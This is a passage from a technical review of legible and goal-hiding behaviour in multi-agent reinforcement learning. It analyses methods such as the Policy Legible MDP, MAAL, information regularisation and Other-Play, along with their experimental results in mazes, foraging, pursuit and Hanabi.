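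The formula also differs from the observer that Miura and Zilberstein describe, which compares an action with the others the agent could have taken, while the Policy Legible MDP compares one goal with another. Suppose an agent stands near exit A, with exit B in the opposite direction. A step towards A has Q-values of 9 for A and 4 for B, and a step towards B has Q-values of 7 for A and 6 for B. If the agent steps towards B, the Policy Legible MDP gives A a probability of 0.73, because A is close and valuable. An observer who also considers the step towards A gives A a probability of 0.12, since an agent heading for A would probably have taken that step instead.

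With two goals, both rules rank the moves in any one state in the same order. They differ in how they reward different states, because the Policy Legible MDP also rewards an agent for being somewhere that suits its own goal better than the others. This is consistent with the wide detour of the apple-picking agent described earlier.

### Multi-Agent Active Legibility

These methods plan for one agent with a passive observer. In a team, the observer also acts, and its movements may need interpreting too. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to agents that learn together. Its method, Multi-Agent Active Legibility (MAAL), works as follows for each agent.

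1. **Start.** The environment gives the agent a goal. The agent considers every possible goal equally likely for each of its partners.
2. **Read the partners.** After each move, the agent updates its belief about a partner's goal by Bayes' rule, bₜ(g) ∝ π̂(a | o, g) · bₜ₋₁(g). Here π̂ is the agent's model of how a partner with goal g would act, and o is what the agent observes. A recurrent network can do this job instead.
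3. **Estimate how the partners read it.** In centralised training, the agent simply gets the partners' current beliefs about its goal. Otherwise it has to infer them from what the partners do, for example from whether a follower has turned towards the right exit. With several partners it takes a weighted average, and the designer can give more weight to partners whose understanding matters more.
4. **Act.** The policy's inputs are the agent's observation, its own goal and its beliefs about the partners' goals. The agent explores with ε-greedy.
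5. **Add the legibility bonus.** The agent compares the partners' belief about its goal before and after its action. If the belief has moved closer to the truth, it adds the improvement, multiplied by a *legibility weight* β, to the task reward. If the belief has moved away, it subtracts.
6. **Learn.** An ordinary single-agent algorithm, such as Q-learning, updates the policy with the adjusted reward.

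The agent's policy takes as input what it infers about other agents' goals, and its reward depends partly on what they infer about its own. In one test task with three agents, the first knows the target, the second can watch only the first, and the third can watch only the second. The second agent must therefore both work out where the first is going and make its own destination clear to the third. If it guesses wrong, its legible movement passes the mistake on to the third agent.

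The policy's inputs in step 4 leave out the estimate from step 3, so the policy gets no direct information about what the partner already believes. The bonus depends on those beliefs, and Miura and Zilberstein showed that the best legible action does too. In the maze task, the leader can see where the follower is, which gives it a partial clue. The random moves in step 4 also make the follower's evidence less clear, and MAAL has no equivalent of SAD's extra input.

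### What the bonus rewards

Liu and colleagues measure the distance between belief and truth with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(b ‖ g) = Σₖ b(k) · log(b(k) / g(k))

Here b is the partner's belief and g is the truth, which gives probability 1 to the true goal g\* and 0 to all the others. The published formula is unusable as it stands, because if the partner gives any probability to a wrong goal, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. Until the partner is certain of g\*, the fall in divergence is therefore one infinity minus another, which is undefined.

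Reversing the two distributions solves the problem. D(g ‖ b) has only one non-zero term and equals −log b(g\*), minus the log probability of the true goal. It is zero when the partner is certain of the truth, and infinite only when the partner has ruled the truth out. With this quantity, the bonus for one action is

β · (log bₜ(g\*) − log bₜ₋₁(g\*))

An action that doubles the partner's belief in the true goal therefore earns β · log 2, or 0.69β, whether the belief rises from 10% to 20% or from 50% to 100%. A program could instead keep the published order and replace the zeros with a small number, but the size of the bonus would depend on that number. For a partner who considers four exits equally likely, the reversed divergence is 1.39, while the published one is about 9 if each zero is replaced with one in a million.

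Another difficulty is that, without discounting, a leader who reveals the exit at once earns the same total bonus as one who reveals it on the last step. The bonuses *telescope* when summed over an episode. The term for each intermediate belief is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only β times the difference between the first divergence and the last. Since arriving at an exit usually shows which one was right, nearly every successful episode earns the same bonus.

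The table compares two leaders in a four-exit maze, with β = 1. One fully reveals the exit on move 1 and the other on move 10. The last row uses a different rule that subtracts the remaining divergence at every step, much as the Legible MDP does with its own distance measure.

| Rule | Reveals on move 1 | Reveals on move 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MAAL bonus, no discounting | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| MAAL bonus, γ = 0.9 | 1.39 | 0.54 |
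| Remaining divergence subtracted at every step, no discounting | 0 | −12.5 |

With discounting, the agent earns more by revealing its goal early. If Dₜ is the divergence after move t and the goal is clear by the end, the discounted sum of the bonuses, before multiplying by β, is D₀ − (1 − γ) · Σₜ γ^(t−1) · Dₜ, where the sum starts at t = 1. The bonus therefore penalises each step of ambiguity, but only with a factor of 1 − γ, which is 0.1 for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 for γ = 0.99. Liu and colleagues begin from an objective that subtracts the divergence itself. Replacing it with the change in divergence gives the agent a much weaker incentive to reveal its goal early.

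Revealing the goal early can also increase the task reward. A follower who understands the goal sooner takes a shorter route, and the leader also benefits if the team can finish only when both have arrived. This incentive exists even when β = 0, but the leader then has to discover it by trial and error, from a reward that arrives many moves later. The bonus gives the leader feedback on the move that revealed the goal.

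The size of the bonus suggests that this may be its main role. With four exits and the reversed divergence, the bonuses in an episode total at most 1.39β, or 0.014 at β = 0.01, the better of two weights in the main comparison. Liu and colleagues state a penalty of 0.1 for each step in the maze, so the bonus alone could not offset even one extra step. The penalty in their program was probably lower, since an average reward of 0.89 out of 1 would allow only about one step per episode at 0.1 each. At a penalty of 0.01, the bonus would offset one extra step. Any longer detour is worthwhile only if the partner's response raises the reward enough to make up for it.

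### Could an agent collect the bonus forever?

Extra rewards can lead an agent away from its task. Liu and colleagues, drawing on a 1999 analysis by Ng, Harada and Russell, give the example of an agent that earns 100 points for reaching its goal and 2 extra points for each of two steps on the way. If the agent can return to the start and repeat those steps, it may circle indefinitely and never reach the goal. An agent rewarded for legibility might similarly make its goal clear, then unclear, then clear again.

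They rule this out by requiring that the observer have the same belief about the agent's goal whenever the agent is in the same state. A loop then starts and ends with the same divergence, so its bonuses sum to zero, while the steps still reduce the agent's total reward. This argument is correct when rewards are not discounted.

The published proof has a gap when rewards are discounted. According to the proof, the total bonus from a loop is still at most zero, but it can be slightly positive because the gain comes before the loss. If the divergence goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1 with γ = 0.9, the agent receives a total bonus of β(1 − 0.9) = 0.1β, even though the condition holds.

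The gain from looping is usually harmless because the discounted sum of the bonus is limited. The divergence is never negative, so by the formula for that sum, an agent can never collect more than β · D₀. Repeating this loop forever would earn 0.53β, while revealing the goal once and leaving it clear earns the full 1β, so looping is never the best way to earn the bonus. An agent would neglect its task for the bonus only if β were large compared with the task reward.

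The condition is also hard to meet. It holds exactly for an observer who uses Dragan and colleagues' formula, since the resulting belief depends only on where the agent started and where it is now. If the observer updates on each action, as in MAAL, the belief generally depends on the route as well, and the same may be true of a recurrent network. Liu and colleagues call the condition necessary, but their argument shows at most that it is sufficient. If the observer is more confused after a loop than before it, the agent loses reward by looping and the task is equally safe.

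### What each method has to assume

The Policy Legible MDP needs the optimal Q-values for every goal before the legible agent can start learning. This is reasonable when one robot moves through a known room, but in a team, the value of an action depends on the partners' policies, which change as they learn. Faria and colleagues therefore train the agents in two stages. All the agents first learn to play efficiently together. The designer then freezes some of them, and the others learn from the legibility reward while playing with the frozen agents.

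MAAL needs no such preparation, because the agents learn the task and the signalling together from interaction, but its training loop gives every agent the legibility bonus. Faria and colleagues chose the older method partly because they wanted teams in which only the leader was legible. The mathematics of MAAL doesn't require every agent to be legible, however, and a designer could set β to zero for some of them.

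The more important difference is who the behaviour is legible to. The Policy Legible MDP calculates what somebody who expects sensible behaviour would infer, without checking whether the actual partner has understood, so its signals should also make sense to a stranger with that expectation. MAAL can use the partner's real belief, which is better evidence of what that partner has understood. But in the maze, the follower learns the true exit after each episode and adjusts how it reads the leader. If the leader happened to take a step back before heading for exit B, the follower could learn to treat that step as a signal for B. The bonus would then reinforce the habit, although nobody else would understand it.

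Designers who already have a planning program need neither method. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, a 2021 workshop paper reposted in 2026, Persiani and Hellström (2026) ask a standard planner for 50 to 200 different plans that reach the goal. They score each plan by how well an observer could recognise the goal along the way, subtract a penalty for its length, and choose the best. Without the penalty, some of the chosen plans contained loops that made them several times longer than the shortest plan. The observer judges each goal by dividing the lowest cost of any plan that reaches it by the lowest cost of any such plan that includes the actions seen so far.

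The planner can also score plans on the observer's map instead of its own. In one example, a rescue robot knows about obstacles that its commander cannot see, so the commander may misread an efficient detour as a sign that the robot is going somewhere else. The robot so chooses a route that looks clear on the commander's map, even if it crosses some obstacles. How well this works depends on how accurately the robot guesses what the commander knows.

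A path may be clear to one observer and ambiguous to another who sees less of it. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses the formula and observer model from 2013 to plan motion for such cases, both for paths that reveal the goal and for paths that hide it.

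## When a more legible route helps the team and when it costs too much

When a leader takes a longer route to show where it is going, its partner may understand sooner and save moves. The detour helps the team if the partner saves more moves than the leader adds. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a leader and a follower must meet at one of several exits, and only the leader knows which. If the leader takes the shortest route to exit B, its first five steps could equally lead to exit C. The follower trails behind and makes a detour of its own, and the two make 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer route that points more clearly to B, the follower can take a shortcut, and the total falls to 16.

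The follower saves more than this two-move difference. If the agents move only up, down, left and right, any two routes between the same cells differ in length by an even number of moves, so the leader's longer route adds at least two moves and the follower must save at least four. But a step in the wrong direction wastes at most two moves, the step itself and the one that undoes it. If a detour lets the follower recognise the goal k steps sooner, the follower therefore saves at most 2k moves. A detour that adds ten moves can reduce the total only if the follower recognises the goal more than five steps sooner.

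Whether a detour helps also depends on whether the team wants to minimize its total moves or its finishing time. Suppose that when the leader takes the direct route, it arrives after 8 moves and its follower after 12. When the leader takes a detour, it arrives after 11 and the follower after 10. The detour increases the team's total from 20 moves to 21, but the team finishes after 11 steps instead of 12.

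*Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, reports that agents that signal through their actions often score lower than agents that can send messages, because an action that has to serve both the task and the partner may not be the best one for the task. When several routes are equally short, though, the leader can pick the clearest one without losing efficiency. Persiani and Hellström found that clearer plans were generally less efficient, but some kinds of planning problem left more room for legibility than others.

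### The Lead-Follow Maze

Liu and colleagues tested MAAL, their method of giving agents a bonus for making their goals clear, in a 10-by-16-cell maze with four exits. At the start of each game, only the leader learns which exit is the target, but the leader and follower can watch each other's moves. They succeed when both are at the target exit, and each then gets a reward of 1. Each also loses a little reward for every cell it moves. The leader therefore loses reward for its own detours but not for the follower's wasted moves, and the bonus gives it an extra reason to help the follower avoid them.

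The table shows the average scores after 250,000 games. Liu and colleagues ran each method five or six times.

| Method | Score | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with MAAL | 0.89 | 1.3 hours |
| Independent Q-learning | 0.54 | 0.2 hours |
| VDN | 0.49 | 7.8 hours |
| MADDPG | 0.00 | 3.4 hours |
| QMIX | −0.09 | 10.3 hours |
| DQN with MAAL | −0.11 | 12.8 hours |
| SARSA with MAAL | −0.19 | 0.8 hours |
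| MAVEN | −0.22 | 17.8 hours |

QMIX and MAVEN combine the agents' value estimates in more elaborate ways than VDN, and MADDPG trains each agent with a network that takes every agent's observations and actions as input. Q-learning with MAAL scored higher on average than all four. VDN's score varied so much between runs (standard deviation 0.46) that some runs probably did about as well as MAAL.

MAAL teams scored below zero with two learning algorithms, SARSA and DQN. SARSA is a close relative of Q-learning that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, and DQN is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. The three MAAL teams' scores differ by more than a point, so the choice of learning algorithm made a bigger difference here than the 0.35 points between MAAL and independent Q-learning.

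### How much of the gain comes from legibility

Legibility alone does not explain those 0.35 points. MAAL also gives the follower a goal-recognition module, which continually updates an estimate of the target exit and passes it to the follower's policy. The comparison methods apparently have neither the module nor the bonus. A follower that tracks where the leader has been should do better than one that doesn't, even if the leader does not act legibly.

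To isolate the effect of the bonus, Liu and colleagues kept the module and set the legibility weight to zero. With SARSA, the team succeeded in 15% of games at weight zero and 20% with the bonus. With DQN, the bonus raised the success rate by 10%. These gains are much smaller than one might expect from the difference between 0.54 and 0.89. For Q-learning, the published results at weight zero cover recognition but not the task score, so it isn't clear how much of its advantage comes from the bonus.

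The bonus greatly improved recognition. At weight zero, the Q-learning follower identified the right exit in fewer than 70% of games and needed nearly half of the game to do so. As the weight rose, its accuracy approached 100%, and it needed only about a quarter of the game. SARSA's follower also came to identify the exit about that early, but its team still failed four times out of five, so ambiguity was evidently not its main problem.

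Raising the bonus's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 further improved recognition but made the team worse at the task. The Q-learning team's score fell significantly, and DQN's success rate fell sharply. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents were putting too much effort into expressing their goals. The size of the bonus makes this plausible. If the penalty for each step is 0.01, the largest possible bonus offsets about 14 extra steps at the higher weight, which is nearly the width of the maze, compared with one step at the lower weight.

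Part of the apparent gain in speed may also come from how Liu and colleagues measure it. They divide the step at which the follower settles on the right exit by the length of the game, so a follower that settles on step 15 scores 30% in a 50-step game and 20% in a 75-step game. If a higher weight makes the leader wander, the game lasts longer and the follower appears faster even if it settles no sooner. The gain in accuracy doesn't have this problem.

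The second test was a navigation task with the chain of three agents described earlier, in which the leader guides the others past obstacles to one of six landmarks. Liu and colleagues combined MAAL with DDPG and TD3, two algorithms for continuous movement, and with DQN. After 40,000 games, the score was −1.39 with DDPG, −1.55 with TD3 and −1.88 with DQN, where higher is better. MADDPG and MATD3, the multi-agent versions of DDPG and TD3, scored −2.01 and −2.14 without MAAL. VDN scored −1.88, the same as DQN with MAAL.

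The gaps of about 0.6 in the two closest comparisons are large relative to the variation between runs. But MAAL's agents again had a goal-recognition module, this time a recurrent network, and the others did not. The results therefore show that MAAL as a whole can help, without showing how much the leader's clarity contributes. Liu and colleagues' journal abstract makes clear that they built both tasks to need legibility, and they leave open its value in other environments.

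### A legible leader with the same follower

Faria, Melo and Paiva ran a cleaner comparison, because the follower inferred the leader's goals in the same way whether or not the leader was legible. In their foraging task, six food items lie on a square grid, and two agents must come together to pick up each one. The leader knows the order in which to collect them, and the follower must infer the next item from the leader's movements. The leader used either the most efficient policy it had learned or the Policy Legible MDP, which rewards actions that suit the leader's goal better than they suit other possible goals.

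Faria and colleagues ran 250 games per condition on each of seven grid sizes, with the same starting positions and order of items in both conditions. They counted the steps until the team had collected everything, so a leader's detour didn't add to the total if the follower would have arrived later anyway.

The team with the legible leader was significantly faster than the other team on five of the seven grid sizes. It averaged 38 steps to the other team's 39 on the 5×5 grid and 54 to 55 on the 8×8 grid, but neither difference was significant. Its follower also recognised the next item sooner, by half a step to one step per item on grids up to 8×8 and by about 8 to 17 steps on the larger ones.

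The 8×8 result shows that an advantage for the follower may help the team only a little. Since each step of earlier recognition can save the follower at most two moves, the follower could have saved roughly 6 to 12 moves over the six items, but the team finished only one step sooner. Either the leader's detours offset most of the saving, or the follower could not do much with the earlier information.

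The published test statistics let us compare results across grid sizes. Faria and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every game in one condition with every game in the other. Dividing the statistic by the number of pairs gives the chance that a randomly chosen game with a legible leader went faster than one with an efficient leader, counting ties as half. A chance of 50% would mean no difference.

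| Grid | Chance that the legible leader's team finished sooner | Chance that its follower recognised items sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | no significant difference | 57% |
| 6×6 | 58% | 61% |
| 7×7 | 60% | 62% |
| 8×8 | no significant difference | 72% |
| 10×10 | 59% | 76% |
| 15×15 | 59% | 79% |
| 20×20 | 57% | 75% |

Legibility saved more steps on larger grids, and recognition clearly improved more there too. Faria and colleagues conclude that legibility helps more on larger grids because the leader has more routes to choose from. But the legible leader's team was about as likely to win a comparison on a 6×6 grid as on a 20×20 one, and the larger savings in steps may partly reflect the longer games.

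Faria and colleagues call the recognition difference on the 5×5 grid significant but give its p-value as 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They probably dropped a zero, because with 249 games per condition, after they removed one faulty game from each, their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008. They seem to have made the same mistake with the team's result on the 6×6 grid, where they print 0.03 but the statistic corresponds to 0.003. Their conclusion that there is a small but real difference therefore holds in both cases.

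### When the target runs away

Faria and colleagues also tried the two kinds of leader in a pursuit game. Two hunters must catch seven prey in a fixed order that only the leader knows, and the prey keep as far from the hunters as they can. They ran 200 games per condition on each grid.

| Grid | Steps with a legible leader | Steps with an efficient leader | Effect on the follower's recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
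| 10×10 | about 90 | about 113 | sooner |
| 15×15 | about 135 | about 135 | sooner |
| 20×20 | about 315 | about 315 | none |

On the small grid, a legible leader cut the length of the hunt by a fifth. On the 15×15 grid, the follower still identified the next prey sooner, but this did not help the team. On the largest grid, the follower took about 41 steps to identify each prey whichever leader it had.

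Faria and colleagues think the prey benefited from the time the leader spent signalling. On a large grid, prey that have time to move can cluster together, which makes them harder to catch. A detour during pursuit can therefore make the rest of the task harder, whereas in foraging it only adds steps, because the food stays where it is.

A leader that makes its target obvious to a teammate may also reveal it to an opponent watching the same movements, who can then block the way, get there first or protect the target. The pursuit experiment doesn't test this, because the prey move away from the hunters without guessing which of them the hunters will chase next. An opponent that did guess would presumably further reduce the value of a legible leader.

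### Learning to share or hide a goal

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, tested opponents that do read the signal. Their method trains an agent to reveal its goal to a friend or to hide it from a competitor. The agent maximises

E[r] + β · I(A; G | S)

Here E[r] is the expected task reward, and I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between the agent's action A and its goal G in state S, or how much an observer learns about the goal from one action, on average. With two equally likely goals, an agent that always goes left for one and right for the other reveals one bit with its first move, while an agent that goes up for both reveals nothing. A positive β rewards the agent for revealing its goal, and a negative β penalises the agent for doing so.

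The agent learns without an observer or a model of one. It only has to compare what it does for this goal with its average behaviour over all goals. If the observer can see positions but not actions, the designer can use the information in the agent's positions instead. The agent then has to count how often it visits each place under each goal.

Controlling how much information an agent's actions contain about its goal works better for hiding the goal than for sharing it. If the actions contain no information about the goal, no observer can do better than chance by watching them. But a particular observer may fail to extract the information even when there is a lot of it, as Strouse and colleagues point out. An agent trained to share its goal could therefore end up using signals that only a capable or well-trained observer can decode.

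In their first experiment, the goal is either the top left or the top right corner of a 5×5 grid. An agent trained to share its goal usually moves sideways at once, while one trained to hide it goes up for as long as it can before turning. Both still take a shortest route, so neither gives up any reward.

Strouse and colleagues then froze this agent and trained a second one, which had to infer the correct corner by watching the first and get there itself. It took about 30% longer when the first agent hid its goal than when the first agent shared it. When the first agent was neither rewarded nor penalized for information, the result was in between but closer to sharing. An ordinary efficient agent can thus reveal quite a lot by accident.

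In the second experiment, the informed agent has to travel farther to hide its goal. Each agent needs a key to go through one of two doors and can pick up only one key per game. The informed agent can take the key that fits its door, which reveals its goal, or make a longer trip to a master key that opens both. Its competitor starts closer to the doors, so it can win the race if it learns the goal early.

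When Strouse and colleagues trained the informed agent to share its goal or gave it no incentive either way, it always took the short route, and the competitor beat or tied it in nearly every game. When they trained it to hide its goal, it learned to go for the master key in about half of the training runs, and the competitor then beat or tied it in far fewer than half the games. This agent used extra moves to make its goal ambiguous, whereas a leader uses them to make its goal clear. The detour reduced the agent's reward when it was alone but increased it when an opponent was watching.

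Asking for information can also expose an agent. In the pursuit game in *Strategic Communication under Threat* (La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues, 2025), a pursuer that asks for the evader's position reveals its own.

### Friends and opponents watching at once

An agent with a teammate and an opponent nearby needs a route that only the teammate can interpret. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, point out that this is possible only if the two observers perceive different things and the agent knows what each can perceive. They add that the agent may have to be less clear to its teammate than it could be, to keep its opponent uncertain.

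In their example, two factories hold two packages each, and a truck delivers two of the four. The opponent can't tell any of the packages apart, so it always has six possible pairs to consider. The friend can tell which factory each package came from. If the truck takes one package from each factory, four pairs remain possible for the friend. If it takes both from factory A, the friend knows which pair it is.

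Kulkarni and colleagues measure success as the number of goals the opponent still considers possible minus the number the friend still considers possible, divided by the largest possible difference. The mixed delivery scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4, and the delivery from factory A scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1.

The search program did less well on three standard kinds of planning problem, each with five candidate goals. Its average scores were between 0.24 and 0.36, so the opponent typically had only one to one and a half more goals to consider than the friend. The program accepts the first plan that meets preset limits, so better plans may exist. A slower method that searches for the best plan scored higher on simpler problems but could not handle these harder ones.

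Allies can have this advantage without seeing better than their opponents if they agree beforehand on actions that mean something only to them, as Kulkarni and colleagues note. Both the ally and the opponent see the same movement, but only the ally knows how to interpret it.

*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* considers observers who see different parts of an area. Its planning program gives each observer a weight, positive for friends and negative for opponents. The designer chooses whether the agent heads for a decoy goal while opponents are watching or stays out of their sight.

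The table compares the planned path with a straight line to the goal. Each score is the average probability the observer assigns to the true goal, with earlier observations weighted more heavily.

| What the observers can see | Friend's score, straight line → planned path | Opponent's score, straight line → planned path |
|---|---|---|
| Areas that partly overlap, and the agent avoids the opponent | 0.438 → 0.540 | 0.438 → 0 |
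| The friend's area lies inside the opponent's, and the friend has more weight | 0.431 → 0.390 | 0.442 → 0.400 |
| The opponent's area lies inside the friend's, and the opponent has more weight | 0.442 → 0.369 | 0.431 → 0.368 |

In the first case, the agent passes through the part that only the friend can see, so the friend learns more and the opponent learns nothing. In the other two, the agent uses a decoy that confuses its friend about as much as its opponent, so both scores fall by similar amounts. This is expected when both observers interpret movement in the same way and see much of the same path.

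The paper gives no path lengths, so its results don't show how much this secrecy lengthens the agent's path. The program also optimises only what observers infer, and its paths became more extreme the longer it ran. All the observers in these tests stay still, and the agent knows in advance where they can see and whose side they are on. A real opponent might move, hide its position, or learn to recognise a decoy after seeing it a few times.

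### When a detour is worth making

A legible detour can help only if the leader knows something its partner doesn't. A partner that already knows the goal won't save any moves by being shown it. Liu and colleagues and Faria and colleagues both designed their tasks to meet this condition, with one agent that always knows the goal from the start and others that have to find it out. Faria and colleagues note that real teams often have no fixed leader, and they leave those teams for future work.

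A more legible route also helps only if the partner can see it. In another test in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, a friend could see only part of the area. The path that would be clearest to somebody who saw everything scored 0.333 with this friend, against 0.440 for a straight line, because it curved out of the friend's view. A path planned for what the friend could see scored 0.452. When the partner's view is poor, going straight to the goal may be almost as informative as a path planned for that view.

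A more legible route helps only if the partner recognises the goal early enough to act on it and is competent enough to do so. Before training anything, a designer can roughly check whether the route saves moves by estimating how many steps sooner the partner would recognise the goal and doubling that number. If the result is smaller than the number of extra steps in the leader's detour, the team will make more moves in total. The team may still finish earlier if the partner would have been the last to arrive.

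Finally, the detour should not help an opponent more than it helps the partner, either through the extra time or through the information it reveals. Faria and colleagues suggest that when opponents are present, a leader could switch between legible and efficient behaviour. In their pursuit game, it would signal clearly while the prey were spread out and go straight for the capture once the prey began to cluster. Faria and colleagues have not yet tested such a leader, which would have to judge when signalling was no longer worth the time.

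## Conventions that only the training partner understands

Almost anyone can understand a leader that heads for an exit, because distances are the same for every observer. But in Hanabi, a team trained by self-play can give a hint any meaning that works. Suppose a team uses the colour of a hint to tell a partner which card to play, with one colour for each of the five positions in the hand. The colours can be matched with positions in 5! = 120 ways, and all 120 codes earn the same average score because the colours are interchangeable.

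Training settles on one of these conventions by accident. At first a red hint gives no information about the second card. If the partner happens to play its second card slightly more often after red hints, a red hint becomes slightly more useful when that card is playable. The first agent then gives the hint more often in that situation, and the partner has more reason to respond to it. The two habits reinforce each other until "red" means "play the second card". In another run, with different random numbers, "white" may come to mean the same thing. If every convention is equally likely, two runs have a 1 in 120 chance of agreeing completely, and on average they agree on the meaning of one colour in five.

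The same thing happens in tasks with no hidden information. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which four agents start in the middle of a small grid and earn the most when each goes to a different one of four goals. The agents can share out the goals in roughly 4! = 24 equally good ways. Agents trained with independent PPO, in which each agent applies the PPO algorithm to its own experience, scored 990 with their training partners and 77 with agents from other runs.

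### Hat-guessing codes

No outsider could guess the codes in the hand-written programs mentioned earlier, either. HatBot, a program for five-player Hanabi, uses a trick from puzzles in which people must work out the colour of their own hats. Each player holds four cards and can play or discard any one of them, which gives eight possible instructions, numbered from 0 to 7. There are also eight kinds of hint, since a player can name a colour or a number to any of four teammates.

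Ann works out the best instruction for each teammate, adds the four numbers, and gives the kind of hint that stands for the remainder after dividing the sum by 8. If the instructions are 3, 7, 0 and 5, the sum is 15 and the remainder is 7. Ben, whose instruction is the 3, can see the other three hands and works out that their instructions are 7, 0 and 5, which add up to 12. Only a 3 brings the total to a number with remainder 7, so he knows his instruction is 3. The other three teammates do the same calculation, so one hint gives all four a complete instruction.

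This message does not depend on which card Ann points to. A newcomer who hears that Cem holds a 3 learns nothing else from the hint. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to match remainders with kinds of hint, and they all work equally well if the players ignore what the hint itself reveals.

According to Bard and colleagues, HatBot averaged 22.56 points with five players. A related program, WTFWThat, encodes facts about the cards instead of instructions. It averaged 24.20, 24.83 and 24.89 points with three, four and five players, and got a perfect score in 91.5% of five-player games. With two players, where each hint has only one recipient, it averaged 19.45. Bard and colleagues think that people could learn HatBot's code, but that codes for facts about the cards require too much bookkeeping for them.

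### Self-play and cross-play scores

To find out how much a team relies on a private code, researchers swap its members. Write J(π¹, π²) for the average score when the first player uses policy π¹ and the second uses π². If one training run produces the pair π and another produces the pair ρ, their self-play and cross-play scores are

SP(π) = J(π¹, π²)

XP(π, ρ) = ½ · (J(π¹, ρ²) + J(ρ¹, π²))

Researchers usually train the same algorithm several times with different random seeds, which set the starting network and the random events in training. They average SP over the runs and XP over pairs of different runs, and call the second average *inter-seed cross-play*. The game and the training method are the same in both cases, so a large difference means that the agents relied on something only their training partners knew. A small difference is a good sign only if the scores are high, because agents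 that play at random do equally badly with everyone.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and score 1. Agents from different runs choose the same lever about one time in nine, so their cross-play score is about 0.11.

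The early results in Hanabi were almost as bad. In 2019, Bard and colleagues tested the ten best of their independently trained actor-critic agents in two-player games. Each scored at least 20 points with a copy of itself, but some scored close to zero with every other agent. One agent used colour hints to mean that the partner could discard its fourth card, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play.

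A year later, Hu and colleagues trained SAD 12 times, using four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs. In one pair from different runs, an agent named the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

Rainbow, a form of Q-learning, appeared to be an exception. In *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) trained five Rainbow agents separately. Every pairing of different agents averaged between 18.3 and 19.3 points, about the same as self-play. But the agents did very badly with simple rule-based programs, even though the competent programs among these cooperated well with one another. The separate runs had learned nearly the same convention, so their agents could play together without having trained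 together. Rainbow agents remember only the last action, which may have left them few conventions to choose from. Bard and colleagues found that their own Rainbow agents mostly used number hints to mean that the newest card was playable.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues designed *Other-Play* to stop agents from relying on arbitrary labels. It uses the game's *symmetries*, which are ways of relabelling states, observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping red and blue throughout a game of Hanabi is an example. If Φ is the set of all such relabellings and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after one of them, Other-Play maximises

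J_OP(π) = E_φ [J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where φ is drawn at random from Φ. In practice, each agent gets its own random relabelling of the five colours at the start of every training game. When Ann says "red", Ben may hear "blue". If they use colours to indicate positions, Ben now picks the right position only one time in five, so the code is useless. A hint that means "the card I am pointing to is playable" still works, because Ann points to the same card whatever the players call its colour.

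In the lever game, the nine 1-point levers are interchangeable, so a policy that picks one of them earns 1/9 on average under random relabelling. Picking the 0.9 lever always earns 0.9 because no other lever is equivalent to it. Other-Play therefore chooses the 0.9 lever, which self-play would never choose.

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, with and without the auxiliary task of predicting which cards are playable. The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi.

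| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play lowered self-play scores by at most 0.04 points, so the arbitrary colour codes had hardly helped the original teams. The auxiliary task alone raised cross-play scores more than Other-Play alone did. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on grounded information. Among the networks trained with Other-Play, the simplest cooperated almost perfectly across runs, while the more complicated ones developed different strategies.

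The best Other-Play agent also played with 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. The pairs averaged 15.75 points, against 9.15 when the same people played with a self-play agent. The test was small, but the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on only three.

### What relabelling leaves in place

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries before training starts. In Hanabi, the colours are obviously interchangeable, but in other tasks the symmetries may be hard to find. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) instead builds known symmetries into the network, so that relabelling what an agent sees relabels its actions in the same way. Designers can also apply this method to agents that are already trained.

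Relabelling also removes only the conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. Among the agents that Hu and colleagues trained with SAD and Other-Play, the worst partner used *any* colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This code works equally well however the colours are shuffled. The rules distinguish colour hints from number hints, and the fifth card from the others, so no symmetry of the game turns this convention into one that uses number hints or refers to a different card.

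*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem remains even in a tiny game where the designer knows every symmetry. Two players each pull one of two levers, twice, and see each other's first choice before making the second. They get 1 point each time they match and lose 1 each time they don't. Since the levers are interchangeable, the best they can do in the first round is choose at random. If they match, they can match again in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they have to guess again.

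Both plans average half a point and are optimal under Other-Play. But when one player repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round always leads to a failure in the second, and the pair averages minus half a point. In the experiments, some training runs learned one plan and some the other, so many pairs of agents were incompatible. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a similar problem, and not just imperfect training, may explain the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play for SAD with Other-Play in Hanabi.

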